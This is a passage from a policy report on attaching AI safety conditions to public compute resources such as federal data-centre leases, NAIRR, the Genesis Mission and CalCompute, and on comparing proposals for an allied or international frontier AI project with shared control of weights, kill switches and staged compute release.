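The evaluation term was weaker. It committed the companies that owned or operated the data centre to cooperate, but it set no schedule for tests or standard for passing them, and it gave nobody the power to stop a training run or delay a release. A developer that only rented machines there might never have signed anything with the institute, unless the owner had written the duty to cooperate into the rental contract.

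Officials would have had plenty of room to soften all these terms, which applied only as far as was consistent with the departments' legal authority and with national defence, national security or the public interest. A secretary who believed outside tests would slow American companies could have left the tests out on national-security grounds.

### The revocation

Trump's Executive Order 14318, of 23 July 2025, revoked the earlier order. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offers federal land for data centres but sets no conditions on model weights or evaluation. Leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which mainly protect the base.

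The order also reduced the advantage of building on federal land. Biden's order had reserved much of its help with permits for projects there, while Trump's tries to speed up permits for large data centres on private land too. This may be good policy for building data centres quickly, but it gives up a benefit the government could have offered in exchange for safety conditions. A company that can get a fast permit on private land has less reason to accept such conditions to build on federal land.

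Trump's order does create other opportunities for the government to bargain. It tells the Commerce Department to offer qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans, grants and offtake agreements, in which a buyer promises in advance to purchase some of the output. An offtake agreement for compute would make the government an anchor customer. The order attaches no safety terms to this support, though officials could presumably negotiate some.

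The institute, which the Commerce Department had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, continued its evaluations after the revocation. It already had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that did not depend on their use of federal land. But a developer can withdraw from a voluntary agreement without losing its data centre.

### Four sites and their terms

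The Energy Department asked industry about 16 possible sites for AI data centers in spring 2025. In July it chose four, all of which have a nuclear history. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* compares the requests for proposals that followed.

| Site | Land on offer | Bids due | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | 44,000 acres | 7 November 2025 | Department planned to announce selections by 19 December 2025 |
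| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | about 245 acres | 1 December 2025 | Department not accepting the proposals as of August 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 250–450 acres, from 3,100 available | 6 December 2025 | Amentum chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Paducah, Kentucky | about 785 acres | 30 January 2026 | Brookfield and NextEra chosen in July 2026 |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which sought a tenant for Oak Ridge, required bidders to be American companies with majority domestic ownership and control. The department would screen bidders for foreign influence before selection and monitor the tenant throughout the lease. The tenant would have 15 business days to report a change that made its disclosures inaccurate, such as new foreign owners. The department could end the lease if it found a serious risk that the tenant could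 not reduce, and the tenant could not appeal that finding.

These terms are similar to the gigafactories' ownership rules, and officials could also enforce them by checking company records. The general lease requirements also made construction subject to the department's security rules, and MeriTalk reported that bidders had to show cybersecurity compliance. But these requirements included nothing like the 2025 order's evaluation agreement or its specific protection for weights. The list was not exhaustive, so the department could have asked for more in negotiations.

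The subletting term was probably the most useful one for a landlord concerned about safety. A tenant could not sublet without the department's written approval, which the department could refuse "for any justifiable reason". Data centre developers often build for a single AI company, so the department could have withheld approval until that company agreed to outside evaluations. This power would have been harder to use against an AI company that bought computing time from a cloud service, because cloud customers do not usually lease any part of the building.

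The department also had the right to enter the property at reasonable times, but a visit alone would not show what the chips were training.

The government offered little in return for its terms. It leased the land as is, and the project had to be viable without federal money, apart from possible loans. The department did not offer to buy computing in any of the four invitations. In Idaho, applicants could discuss supplying it with computing or power, according to Holland & Knight (2025). At Oak Ridge, the department hoped that American technology companies would work together in a "consortium model" and that the site might meet some of the national laboratory's computing needs from late 2028.

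By August 2026 the Department of Energy had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). The Savannah River project is still at an early stage. Amentum, an engineering contractor, was to negotiate a phased lease for a data centre with two gigawatts of its own generating capacity (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026).

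The Energy Department's loans may give it more leverage than its land. It can lend up to 80% of the cost of an eligible energy project for up to 30 years, and it monitors the borrower throughout. A $5 billion power plant for a data centre could therefore get a $4 billion federal loan. A lender can require commitments before each payment, as under the CHIPS Act agreements, whereas the landlord at Oak Ridge had no money to withhold. But the loan would go to the power plant's owner, and its terms would apply to an AI developer only if the owner agreed to pass them on.

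### Private land next door

The largest project is near Piketon, Ohio, where the Energy Department owns the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. This site was not one of the four. The Trump administration announced the project in February 2026 as part of a trade deal with Japan. The developer, SB Energy, is a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank, so Oak Ridge's ownership rule would apparently have excluded it.

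SB Energy plans data centres totalling 10 gigawatts. In May it applied for a state permit to build on about 1,016 acres of private land that it has options to buy, mostly farmland beside the federal site. Forster (2026) reported in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* that the company intended to use both properties but had not decided how much to build on each. The federal land is attractive to SB Energy because it would pay no property tax there, but the clean-up of radioactive contamination on the site will continue into the next decade.

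In August OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of the campus for 20 years. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028. Forster (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support, and that OpenAI's buildings might not be on federal land, at least at first.

This gives SB Energy an easy way to avoid conditions that appear only in the ground lease. If the department demanded evaluations of every model trained on its property, SB Energy could put OpenAI's buildings on the farmland and use the federal land for something else. The department could make this less attractive by attaching the same conditions to other things the project needs, such as federal loans.

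Paducah's developers may have fewer alternatives nearby, but land is a small part of the project's cost. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a privately funded investment of more than $100 billion in a 1.8-gigawatt campus, with construction expected to finish in 2031. If moving to a private site added $1 billion, the cost would rise by at most 1%. The site's existing power lines are worth more to a developer than the land, because a new connection can take years. A government that wanted to impose costly terms would do better to bargain over electricity than over land.

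### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) serves people who cannot afford to rent a frontier data centre. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and technology companies. The pilot gives American researchers and teachers access to public supercomputers, commercial cloud credits, data and models. Universities, non-profits and government laboratories can apply, as can small companies that hold certain federal research grants.

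Reviewers consider whether a project fits the programme's priorities, whether the team is ready and how much compute it needs. The first call for projects concentrated on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so the pilot has supported safety research from the start. The call set a priority for funding but did not require applicants in other fields to have their models tested.

NAIRR mostly pools machines that other organisations own. Users must follow the rules of whichever organisation supplies their allocation, and they report on their results to the programme. An operator can suspend the accounts of users who misuse its machine. This is a serious penalty for the people NAIRR serves, since a university group could lose a year's work, but it would barely affect a company with its own cluster. Projects that use confidential data, such as medical records, can go through NAIRR Secure, a separate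 branch with tighter controls.

In January 2023 a federal task force proposed that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a full NAIRR, about 7% of what Amazon's New Carlisle data centre cost. In September 2025 NSF invited proposals for a NAIRR operations centre, with up to $35 million in funding over five years, to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. The money was for coordination and support and would not buy a cluster that could train a frontier model.

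Frontier developers donate to NAIRR. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia all offered resources to the pilot. They would lose nothing if the programme excluded them, and a strict condition might lead some of them to stop contributing.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission gives the Energy Department a more ambitious role. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform, and use that platform to train AI models for science. The order set an August 2026 deadline for a first demonstration on at least one scientific problem.

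The order's language on security is stricter than NAIRR's. The Department of Energy must vet users and collaborators, and outside partners must meet uniform cybersecurity standards and follow rules on classified information, privacy and export controls. The Secretary of Energy reports to the President every year on the platform's operation, users and scientific results. These reports cover the programme as a whole but not the risks of each model. The order leaves the consequences of a breach to the department's agreements with its partners.

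The laboratories' existing practice suggests how those agreements might work. Researchers compete for time on the largest supercomputers through programmes such as INCITE, in which experts judge the science and laboratory staff judge whether the software can run efficiently on the machine. Users pay nothing if they will publish their results, but companies that want to keep theirs secret pay the full cost. The laboratories can close the account of anyone who breaks their rules.

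The department's planned machines are large enough to interest a frontier developer. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a system at Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in the project. A Blackwell B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 at training arithmetic, so Solstice would be equivalent to roughly 230,000 H100s, about a third of New Carlisle's capacity. A company would have to compete with the laboratories' own scientists for time, and probably could not reserve the whole machine for months.

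In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are probably more interested in the laboratories' scientists, experimental data and government business than in chips. Unpublished data from a national laboratory is hard to replace because no commercial cloud sells it, so a safety condition on access to that data might succeed where one on computing time would fail. But the department could not easily take back the benefit once a developer had trained a model on the data.

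### CalCompute

California's law SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, contains a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had included a similar plan in an AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. CalCompute's stated purpose is to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" by supporting research that benefits the public and widening access to compute.

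The law's consortium is a planning committee and does not own any machines. It has 14 members:

- four from universities and national laboratories
- four experts in technology and AI
- three from labour organisations
- three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates

State officials and legislative leaders appoint the committee's members. Frontier developers have no guaranteed seats, although an appointed expert could come from one. This protects the committee from the kind of industry control that Congress chose for SEMATECH. The committee dissolves when it delivers its report, so somebody else would have to govern the cluster.

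The report must estimate CalCompute's cost, suggest sources of money and recommend how to choose projects. The committee could propose safety conditions in the report, but the law does not specify any. The law states a preference for housing the cluster within the University of California, which could accept private donations for it.

SB 53 included no money for any of this, and the CalCompute provisions take effect only when the legislature provides some. The law's deadline for the report is 1 January 2027. Building the cluster would need a further decision and far more money. Suppose CalCompute paid $2 for each hour on an H100, and the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. A single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost:

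10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $139 million

A state programme shared by many research groups would probably not spend that much on one model, but a frontier developer could pay for it without help.

### What SB 53 requires of every large developer

The rest of SB 53 applies wherever a developer trains its models. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers of these models that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

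These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, when they bring in outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased weights. They must follow it, review it every year and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, a case that the EU's AI Act handles poorly. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

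The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not require a developer to pass a test or get permission before training. A developer largely writes its own framework, and the state can punish it for breaking its promises or misleading the public.

CalCompute could add little to these duties for large developers, which are unlikely to need it. But smaller users, such as a start-up below the revenue threshold or a laboratory that adapts an existing model for biology, might have few duties under SB 53. If they depended on CalCompute, the operator could ask for a short risk assessment before approving their projects.

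### Researchers or frontier developers?

There is a good case for reserving public research compute for people who lack it. University groups study questions that companies may neglect, and some check companies' claims about safety, but they cannot easily get the compute they need elsewhere. Giving scarce public machines to a developer that already has hundreds of thousands of chips would displace these groups and gain very little control over the developer. Heavy security reviews could also harm them, since a small laboratory has no staff to handle the paperwork. Most NAIRR projects train nothing close to a frontier model, so light conditions based on each project's risk make more sense.

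The argument for using public resources to bind large developers is that the campuses they are likely to build next need land, permits and enormous amounts of electricity, and a government that helps provide these can reasonably ask for something in return. Biden's order showed that officials could write such terms without waiting for Congress. The terms of a lease or loan could also cover models that a developer trains but never sells.

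Conditions on public resources apply only to companies that choose to use them. If careful developers accept evaluations in exchange for a federal site while a less careful one builds on private land, the conditions slow the careful ones without reducing the greater risk. A law like SB 53 avoids this by covering every developer above its thresholds, but SB 53 requires less than the 2025 order did. The United States could combine the two approaches by setting minimum duties in law and offering faster grid connections or cheap loans to developers that also accept outside evaluation. This would work only if the government stopped giving the same help to developers that do not.

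## Proposals for an allied project to train frontier AI

Two proposals would move the largest training runs into one international project, so that no developer could easily reach the frontier without it. Developers can do without the land or computing time to which other proposals attach conditions. Belfield describes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a treaty organisation called "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which draws on his earlier study of Intelsat with Rose Hadshar. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom would instead leave AGI development to private companies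 with shareholders all over the world.

| | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, allied democracies, leading companies | Nine founding states; other states and large companies may join | Anyone who buys shares |
| Votes | United States decides after consulting the others | By equity, 52% American; stricter rule for major decisions | By shares, some with extra votes |
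| Owner of the models | The partnership, which may license them | The project | The companies |
| Safety terms | Risk assessment before training, tests throughout, protection against state spies | Votes on release, divided control of weights, kill switches | Whatever the host government requires |
| Hold over outsiders | First claim on the newest chips | Ban on unapproved runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | National law |

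### Belfield's allied partnership

The partnership would include Britain, Canada, Australia, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield compares it to the American-led F-35 programme. He considers decisions by consensus, by one vote per state and by votes weighted by contribution, but each method risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects the United States to make the decisions and the other members to have the right to complain and leave. A threat to leave would be serious from the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but much less so from a country that had contributed only money.

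The partners would start with a pilot, in which they would promise to buy the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster and train one frontier model on it. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Members could use the finished model over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed operators in each country. Licensed operators could serve local users more efficiently, but each would be another place where the weights could be stolen, and somebody would have to check that no operator retrained the model for a dangerous purpose.

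Under Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively, until it moved on to the next generation. Private rivals would still be allowed to train frontier models, but it would cost them more. An outsider limited to H100s, for example, would need more than twice as many chips as a partnership with Blackwells.

The partnership therefore depends on three other institutions. Suppose it expels an American developer for refusing a safety test:

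- **Domestic regulation** would stop the developer from simply training the model elsewhere in the United States. The developer would need the regulator's approval for any large run.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement** would make it harder to move abroad. Countries that produce advanced chips, or the machines to make them, would refuse large exports to any state with inadequate rules.
- **An International AI Agency** would decide which states had adequate rules. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would set common standards and check compliance, eventually with inspections.

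The agreement would begin with a register of advanced chips. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough at first. Auditors could then check a random sample. A chip's reply to a coded message could also help to prove its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the sender.

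These institutions would restrain the United States least. Nvidia is an American company, so a threat to cut off its chips would mean little to the American government, though the Netherlands could still withhold chipmaking machines and Taiwan could withhold manufacturing. The agency would also take a long time to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its members did not agree on a model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield expects his scheme to take years or decades.

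### Who would control Intelsat for AGI

The founders in MacAskill's plan are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is more important to that chain than any of these four, but MacAskill leaves it out so that China could join more easily later. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for chip factories.

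The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, half of it split equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which AI company does the work, what values the model should follow, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that this gives allies real influence over a few important questions, while American control of the rest keeps the project quick and makes it acceptable in Washington.

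The draft treaty attached to the plan omits the founders' separate vote, and this could remove the check altogether. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the other shares counted, the American share of the vote would be:

52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5%

That is just over two thirds, so the United States could make every major decision alone. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52%, as the plan's summary implies, or by restoring the founders' vote.

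Even with both safeguards, the other members could not pass a major decision over US opposition, because they would have at most 48% of the votes. Major decisions include enforcing the treaty, so the US government could block any penalty for its own breach, much as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action against themselves.

MacAskill calls the arrangement interim. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of the first AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's founders made a similar bargain when everyone expected the American lead to shrink. With AGI, the lead might grow instead. Forethought acknowledged in the earlier study that the United States would then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Its partners would also have less to bargain with.

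### Dividing the weights and the off switch

The plan's physical safeguards are for the case in which the United States builds AGI with its partners and then seizes it. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States. The weights would stay encrypted, and only six founders together could decrypt them. MacAskill suggests a standard technique called Shamir's secret sharing in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan. It hides a decryption key, *k*, in a curve with random coefficients:

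*y* = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each of the nine founders receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal *k*, while any five fit every possible key equally well.

This works well for weights in storage. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights to train or run the model, and whoever controls the building could then try to copy them. Special hardware could make copying harder, but the founders would still need their own inspectors at the American sites and a way to stop work there if those inspectors lost access.

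Under one proposal, leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If each could act alone, one small member could halt the project over an unrelated dispute. Bostrom describes a better version, in which the machines run only while enough countries keep sending a signed message. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stop sending them to shut the machines down.

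MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. In his milder variant, each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. If ownership followed equity, the eight smaller founders would each own about 2% of the chips, so one of them could do little alone. Neither version would recover weights that somebody had already copied.

### Safety terms that depend on the ban

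Members of Intelsat for AGI would not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved. They would also accept oversight to ensure that the model could not do much of the work of AI research by itself. The threshold is only twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and a site like New Carlisle could reach it in about six weeks. Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits and access to some models if they respected the ban, and would lose all AI-related trade if they did not.

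Several of the project's safety terms would be worth much less without this ban:

| Safety term | If members can train elsewhere | If the ban holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing to study a risk | Competitors catch up during the pause | No other member gains from it |
| Refusing to develop a dangerous ability | Another developer may do so | Members' largest models lack it, unless the project approves an exception |
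| Delaying a release | Customers can buy a similar model | Members have no close substitute |
| Testing the project's models | Tests cover only those models | Tests cover most of the members' frontier models |
| Encrypting the project's weights | Protection works, but thieves have other targets | Protection works, and thieves have fewer targets |

Securing model weights and testing models would have some value even if the project had many competitors. Pauses and refusals depend most on the ban, because without it, rivals could take what a member gives up by accepting them.

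The ban has a loophole because Forethought's plan does not list approving outside training runs among the major decisions. The United States could apparently exempt an American company without its partners' agreement, and it seems it could raise the compute threshold the same way. Adding both decisions to the list would protect the partners much better if the United States did not intend to keep the ban, while requiring it to give up little if it did.

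The ban also would not bind China unless China joined or valued the trade enough to comply. A long pause would still be risky if a Chinese developer was close behind. Bostrom argues that an international project, whether modeled on Intelsat or the physics laboratory CERN, does nothing by itself to stop competitors. Only a separate agreement among the states capable of competing could do that.

One idea in Forethought's series is a narrower ban that restricts only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and leaves developers free to work on useful ones such as forecasting. This might attract more support, because companies would lose less business and might resist less. Forethought is unsure whether it is technically feasible, and there is good reason for doubt, since a model that programs well is likely to be useful for AI research too.

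### Open global investment

Bostrom describes his alternative as "basically the status quo" with two improvements. Governments would encourage investors from many countries, and would promise not to seize the companies if AI became enormously valuable. There could be one leading company or several. He proposes it without much conviction, mainly so that people can compare it with the other options.

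Investors might buy three classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anybody could buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. This would reward countries for accepting safety rules, though it could concentrate control. Suppose a company issued 900 million shares with one vote each and 1 million with 1,000 votes each. Holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have 53% of the votes but only 0.1% of the shares.

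Safety conditions would come mainly from the host government rather than shareholders. The government could vet staff, block a product or halt development until a company met its standards. If it wanted a single project, it could license one company and keep chips from the others, which would have much the same effect at home as MacAskill's ban. If it allowed several companies, each would still worry that a pause would help the others. Bostrom accepts that ordinary regulation may be too slow for this technology and suggests placing officials inside the company, or even forming a public-private partnership. Such arrangements would bring his model close to Belfield's.

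The promises to investors could conflict with safety. Bostrom suggests putting data centres and intellectual property in several countries to discourage the American government from seizing the company. The company could use those foreign sites to continue a training run that the American government had ordered it to stop, unless the host countries enforced the order. Governments that owned shares would also lose money from a delay, as the American government now could through its shares in Intel.

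### Is there time for a treaty?

Bostrom's main practical argument is that a new international body would take too long to set up. No such body runs a frontier AI project today, whereas companies, stock exchanges and property law already exist. A treaty could come later, once governments were ready.

Intelsat is the best counterexample, since Forethought points out that its interim agreements took only two years to set up. But Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the agreements existed, and the Europeans were in no position to hold out for better terms. Airbus may be a better guide to talks in which every government has interests to protect. Its first Franco-German agreement came more than four years after Britain's proposal. Even two years is long compared with a frontier training run, which takes a few months.

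Bostrom is probably right that investors could act sooner than diplomats. However, his model saves time on ownership and management, and much less on restraining competitors in other countries, which would need an international agreement whoever owned the leading project. He replies that if states ever became willing to close their own projects for a joint one, they might do the same for an American company in which they held shares. He concedes that they might find a joint project easier to accept. This seems likely, since few governments would want to explain to voters why they had shut down a national company to help a foreign one.

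### More members and more leaks

The physicist Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, passed secrets from the wartime American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union. Belfield expects American officials to remember him when they consider sharing AI with allies. Suppose that each country with a copy of the weights had an independent 2% chance of losing it in a given year. With nine such countries, the chance of at least one theft would be:

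1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

A country can vote on the project's decisions without holding a full copy of the model. Belfield would keep the clusters in the United States under the protection of its security agencies, and MacAskill would give each founding country only an encrypted part of the model. Both proposals also rely on existing trust between intelligence partners, but four of MacAskill's nine founding countries are outside the Five Eyes. Staff would be a security risk wherever the clusters were located. Protection against a determined state could mean background checks on their families and finances, limits on travel, and work in windowless rooms. Belfield warns that these measures would make it harder to recruit and keep researchers.

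Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the opposite argument, that one project would be easier to guard than several, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each, but it would be a more attractive target. A government could also require strong security from several companies instead. Hadshar and Davidson could not tell which effect would be larger.

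### One project and concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good. Competitors have the expertise to notice misconduct in a rival and a reason to expose it. They also sell AI widely because they need customers, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself and the government it worked with. At worst, a small group could use those systems to take permanent control of a country.

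Defenders of a joint project reply that power is already concentrated. When Belfield wrote, only four or five large technology companies and their partners could train frontier models, and rising costs would reduce the number further. A joint project could also let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and its rules could forbid political lobbying. Forethought considered such rules in 2024 and judged them a weaker safeguard than competition, because a project with enormous power could later ignore them.

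Foreign members would answer part of this objection. They could expose a plan to misuse the model, and a leader who wanted to seize power would have to deceive several governments. But they would not replace independent developers, who could build a comparable system and compare results. The protection would depend on how much the members could see and block, so the votes and kill switches in MacAskill's plan matter. Belfield's allies would offer less protection because they would only be consulted.

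### Would it slow the race or speed it up?

MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. If its rivals' training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the total power of new AI chips has grown, they would need this long to reach a run ten times larger:

ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years

The figure is 1.2 years for a run three times larger. MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result, but he thinks this is worth it because the project could use its lead to go slowly at the most dangerous stage, when AI systems could also do much of the safety research.

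That plan could fail if China combined its own projects in response, or stole the weights and erased the lead in a day. Better algorithms could also let a rival catch up with less compute. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China would find it hard to explain a voluntary pause, so a commitment to pause would be more credible if members agreed on the trigger and the length before paying for the larger run.

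Belfield expects a joint project to alarm rivals less than a purely American one. Preparing a surprise attack in secret would be harder with several allies involved, and the project could share edited risk assessments and test results with China. This might calm fears of a sudden attack, but it would do less about the fear of falling permanently behind, which a successful project would make worse.

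### Would the United States join?

An allied project would give the United States foreign researchers, a more secure supply of chips and partners to share the cost. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the United States still preferred to work alone, other countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets or build a rival project. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close.

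The threats would be hard to carry out. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could replace it. He thinks an allied project without the United States could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from France, Canada and Scandinavia, but he regards it as a distant second best, useful mainly for persuading the United States to include its allies properly.

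MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI progress will be less explosive than he had feared and that companies will solve the main safety problems for ordinary commercial reasons.

Forethought's series also includes a smaller proposal for the United States. When AI passed an agreed level of ability, the American government would halt frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. This would not require a shared cluster or a permanent American commitment in advance. But Intelsat's interim agreements took two years, so governments would need to have most of the treaty text ready before the pause began.

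## Conditions that could be written for a training run

Belfield and MacAskill leave open most of the daily rules of a shared cluster, such as what a developer must disclose before its job starts and who decides whether the job may continue. A consortium would have to settle these in its contracts with users. Suppose a developer asks for 40,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, the whole of a large European gigafactory at its minimum opening size. The contract could divide the run into eight steps and release the compute in three blocks of 30 days:

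| Step | What the member shows | Who checks | What the operator can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and purpose | Owners, funders, intended use of the model | Operator, with government help on foreign ownership | The reservation |
| Planned size | Dates, FLOP, data, starting weights, other sites | Operator and a public safety institute | The reservation |
| Security audit | Protection of the weights on site and at their destination | Accredited auditor | Accounts on the machines |
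| First block (days 1–30) | Use that matches the plan | Operator | The other 60 days |
| Checkpoint tests | A copy of the model saved on day 30 | Outside evaluator | The third block |
| Later blocks (days 31–90) | Acceptable results and repairs to any faults | Independent panel | Whatever compute remains |
| Final evaluation | The finished model, with and without its safeguards | Outside evaluator, then the panel | Permission to move the weights; chips for serving customers |
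| Release of the weights | Who will receive them and how they will protect them | Panel and auditor | Only future compute, once the weights have left |

### How large the run would be

An H100-equivalent in a well-run cluster does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The full run would therefore come to:

40,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 12 times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and slightly above the threshold in California's SB 53. Now suppose public bodies have bought 20% of the site's capacity, and their safety conditions apply only to the users they send there. Those users would share 8,000 chips:

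8,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the conditions required a safety case for every run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a public user could train on all 8,000 chips for almost a year before having to write one. A commercial customer could pass the same threshold on the other 32,000 chips in just over 90 days and would have no obligation to the public bodies. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would require public users to write a safety case after 36 days. University groups and start-ups would then be covered, but the largest run in the building would still be exempt.

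The public bodies could instead refuse to buy any computing time unless the operator put the same conditions into every customer's contract, as the gigafactory call does with user screening. They would have the most leverage before the site is built. The conditions would still not cover the largest training runs, which would happen elsewhere because this whole site would need about a year to match the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

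### The application

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess risks before, during and after training. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what a company could disclose before it starts training. The list includes the dates, expected FLOP, training data, the abilities the company expects the model to have, the cluster and its owner, security measures, and the evaluators and how many weeks they will have. Belfield thinks this would add little work, because a company planning such an expensive run already has the information.

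The operator can check some of these answers against each other. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. For a model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That fits the request for 40,000 chips. (The formula counts only the weights a model uses on each token.) If the developer declared 10 trillion tokens, three quarters of the compute would have no stated use. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as experiments or time lost to breakdowns, but the operator should ask for that explanation before reserving the chips.

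The declared purpose is much harder to check. It is still worth asking for, because lying about it would break the contract, and the consortium could then act without first proving that the model was dangerous.

Release dates and costs are commercial secrets, which raises a problem for a body that competitors run. Belfield notes that companies can share such information with a government without the competition-law concerns of sharing it privately with a few rivals. The application should therefore go to the operator's own staff and the safety institute, but not to the members' representatives on the board.

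### The security audit

Each step up RAND's scale of security levels is more expensive and less convenient. Belfield warns that SL5, the highest, would change how AI companies work, with more vetting of staff and tighter limits on access to hardware and software. A consortium could reasonably ask for SL3 on this run and set a date for SL4, provided that the auditor also examined the developer's offices and laptops, because guarding the data centre does little good if a thief can log in with a researcher's password.

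How strictly members would follow such a standard depends partly on who enforces it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven security regimes in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and then compared four approaches for AI:

- **A law** covering every high-risk developer would give the best protection, including against states. Inspectors could suspend a developer's operations. It would also cost the industry most.
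- **Authorisation for federal use** would bind only developers that wanted government business. Its requirements could not be too strict, or developers would stay away.
- **Industry certification** would cost developers less and draw on their expertise, but they would lose little except reputation if they failed.
- **Self-regulation with government help**, such as shared intelligence and staff vetting, would impose no burden and protect only the companies that chose to take part.

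A compute consortium would resemble the second and third approaches, since nobody would have to join. It could impose a stronger penalty than a certifier, because it could withhold scarce chips as well as a certificate. Mitch and colleagues also recommend corrective action plans, which give a company a deadline to repair a fault before suspension. These plans would suit a missing guard or an outdated access list, but not a case where somebody was found copying the weights.

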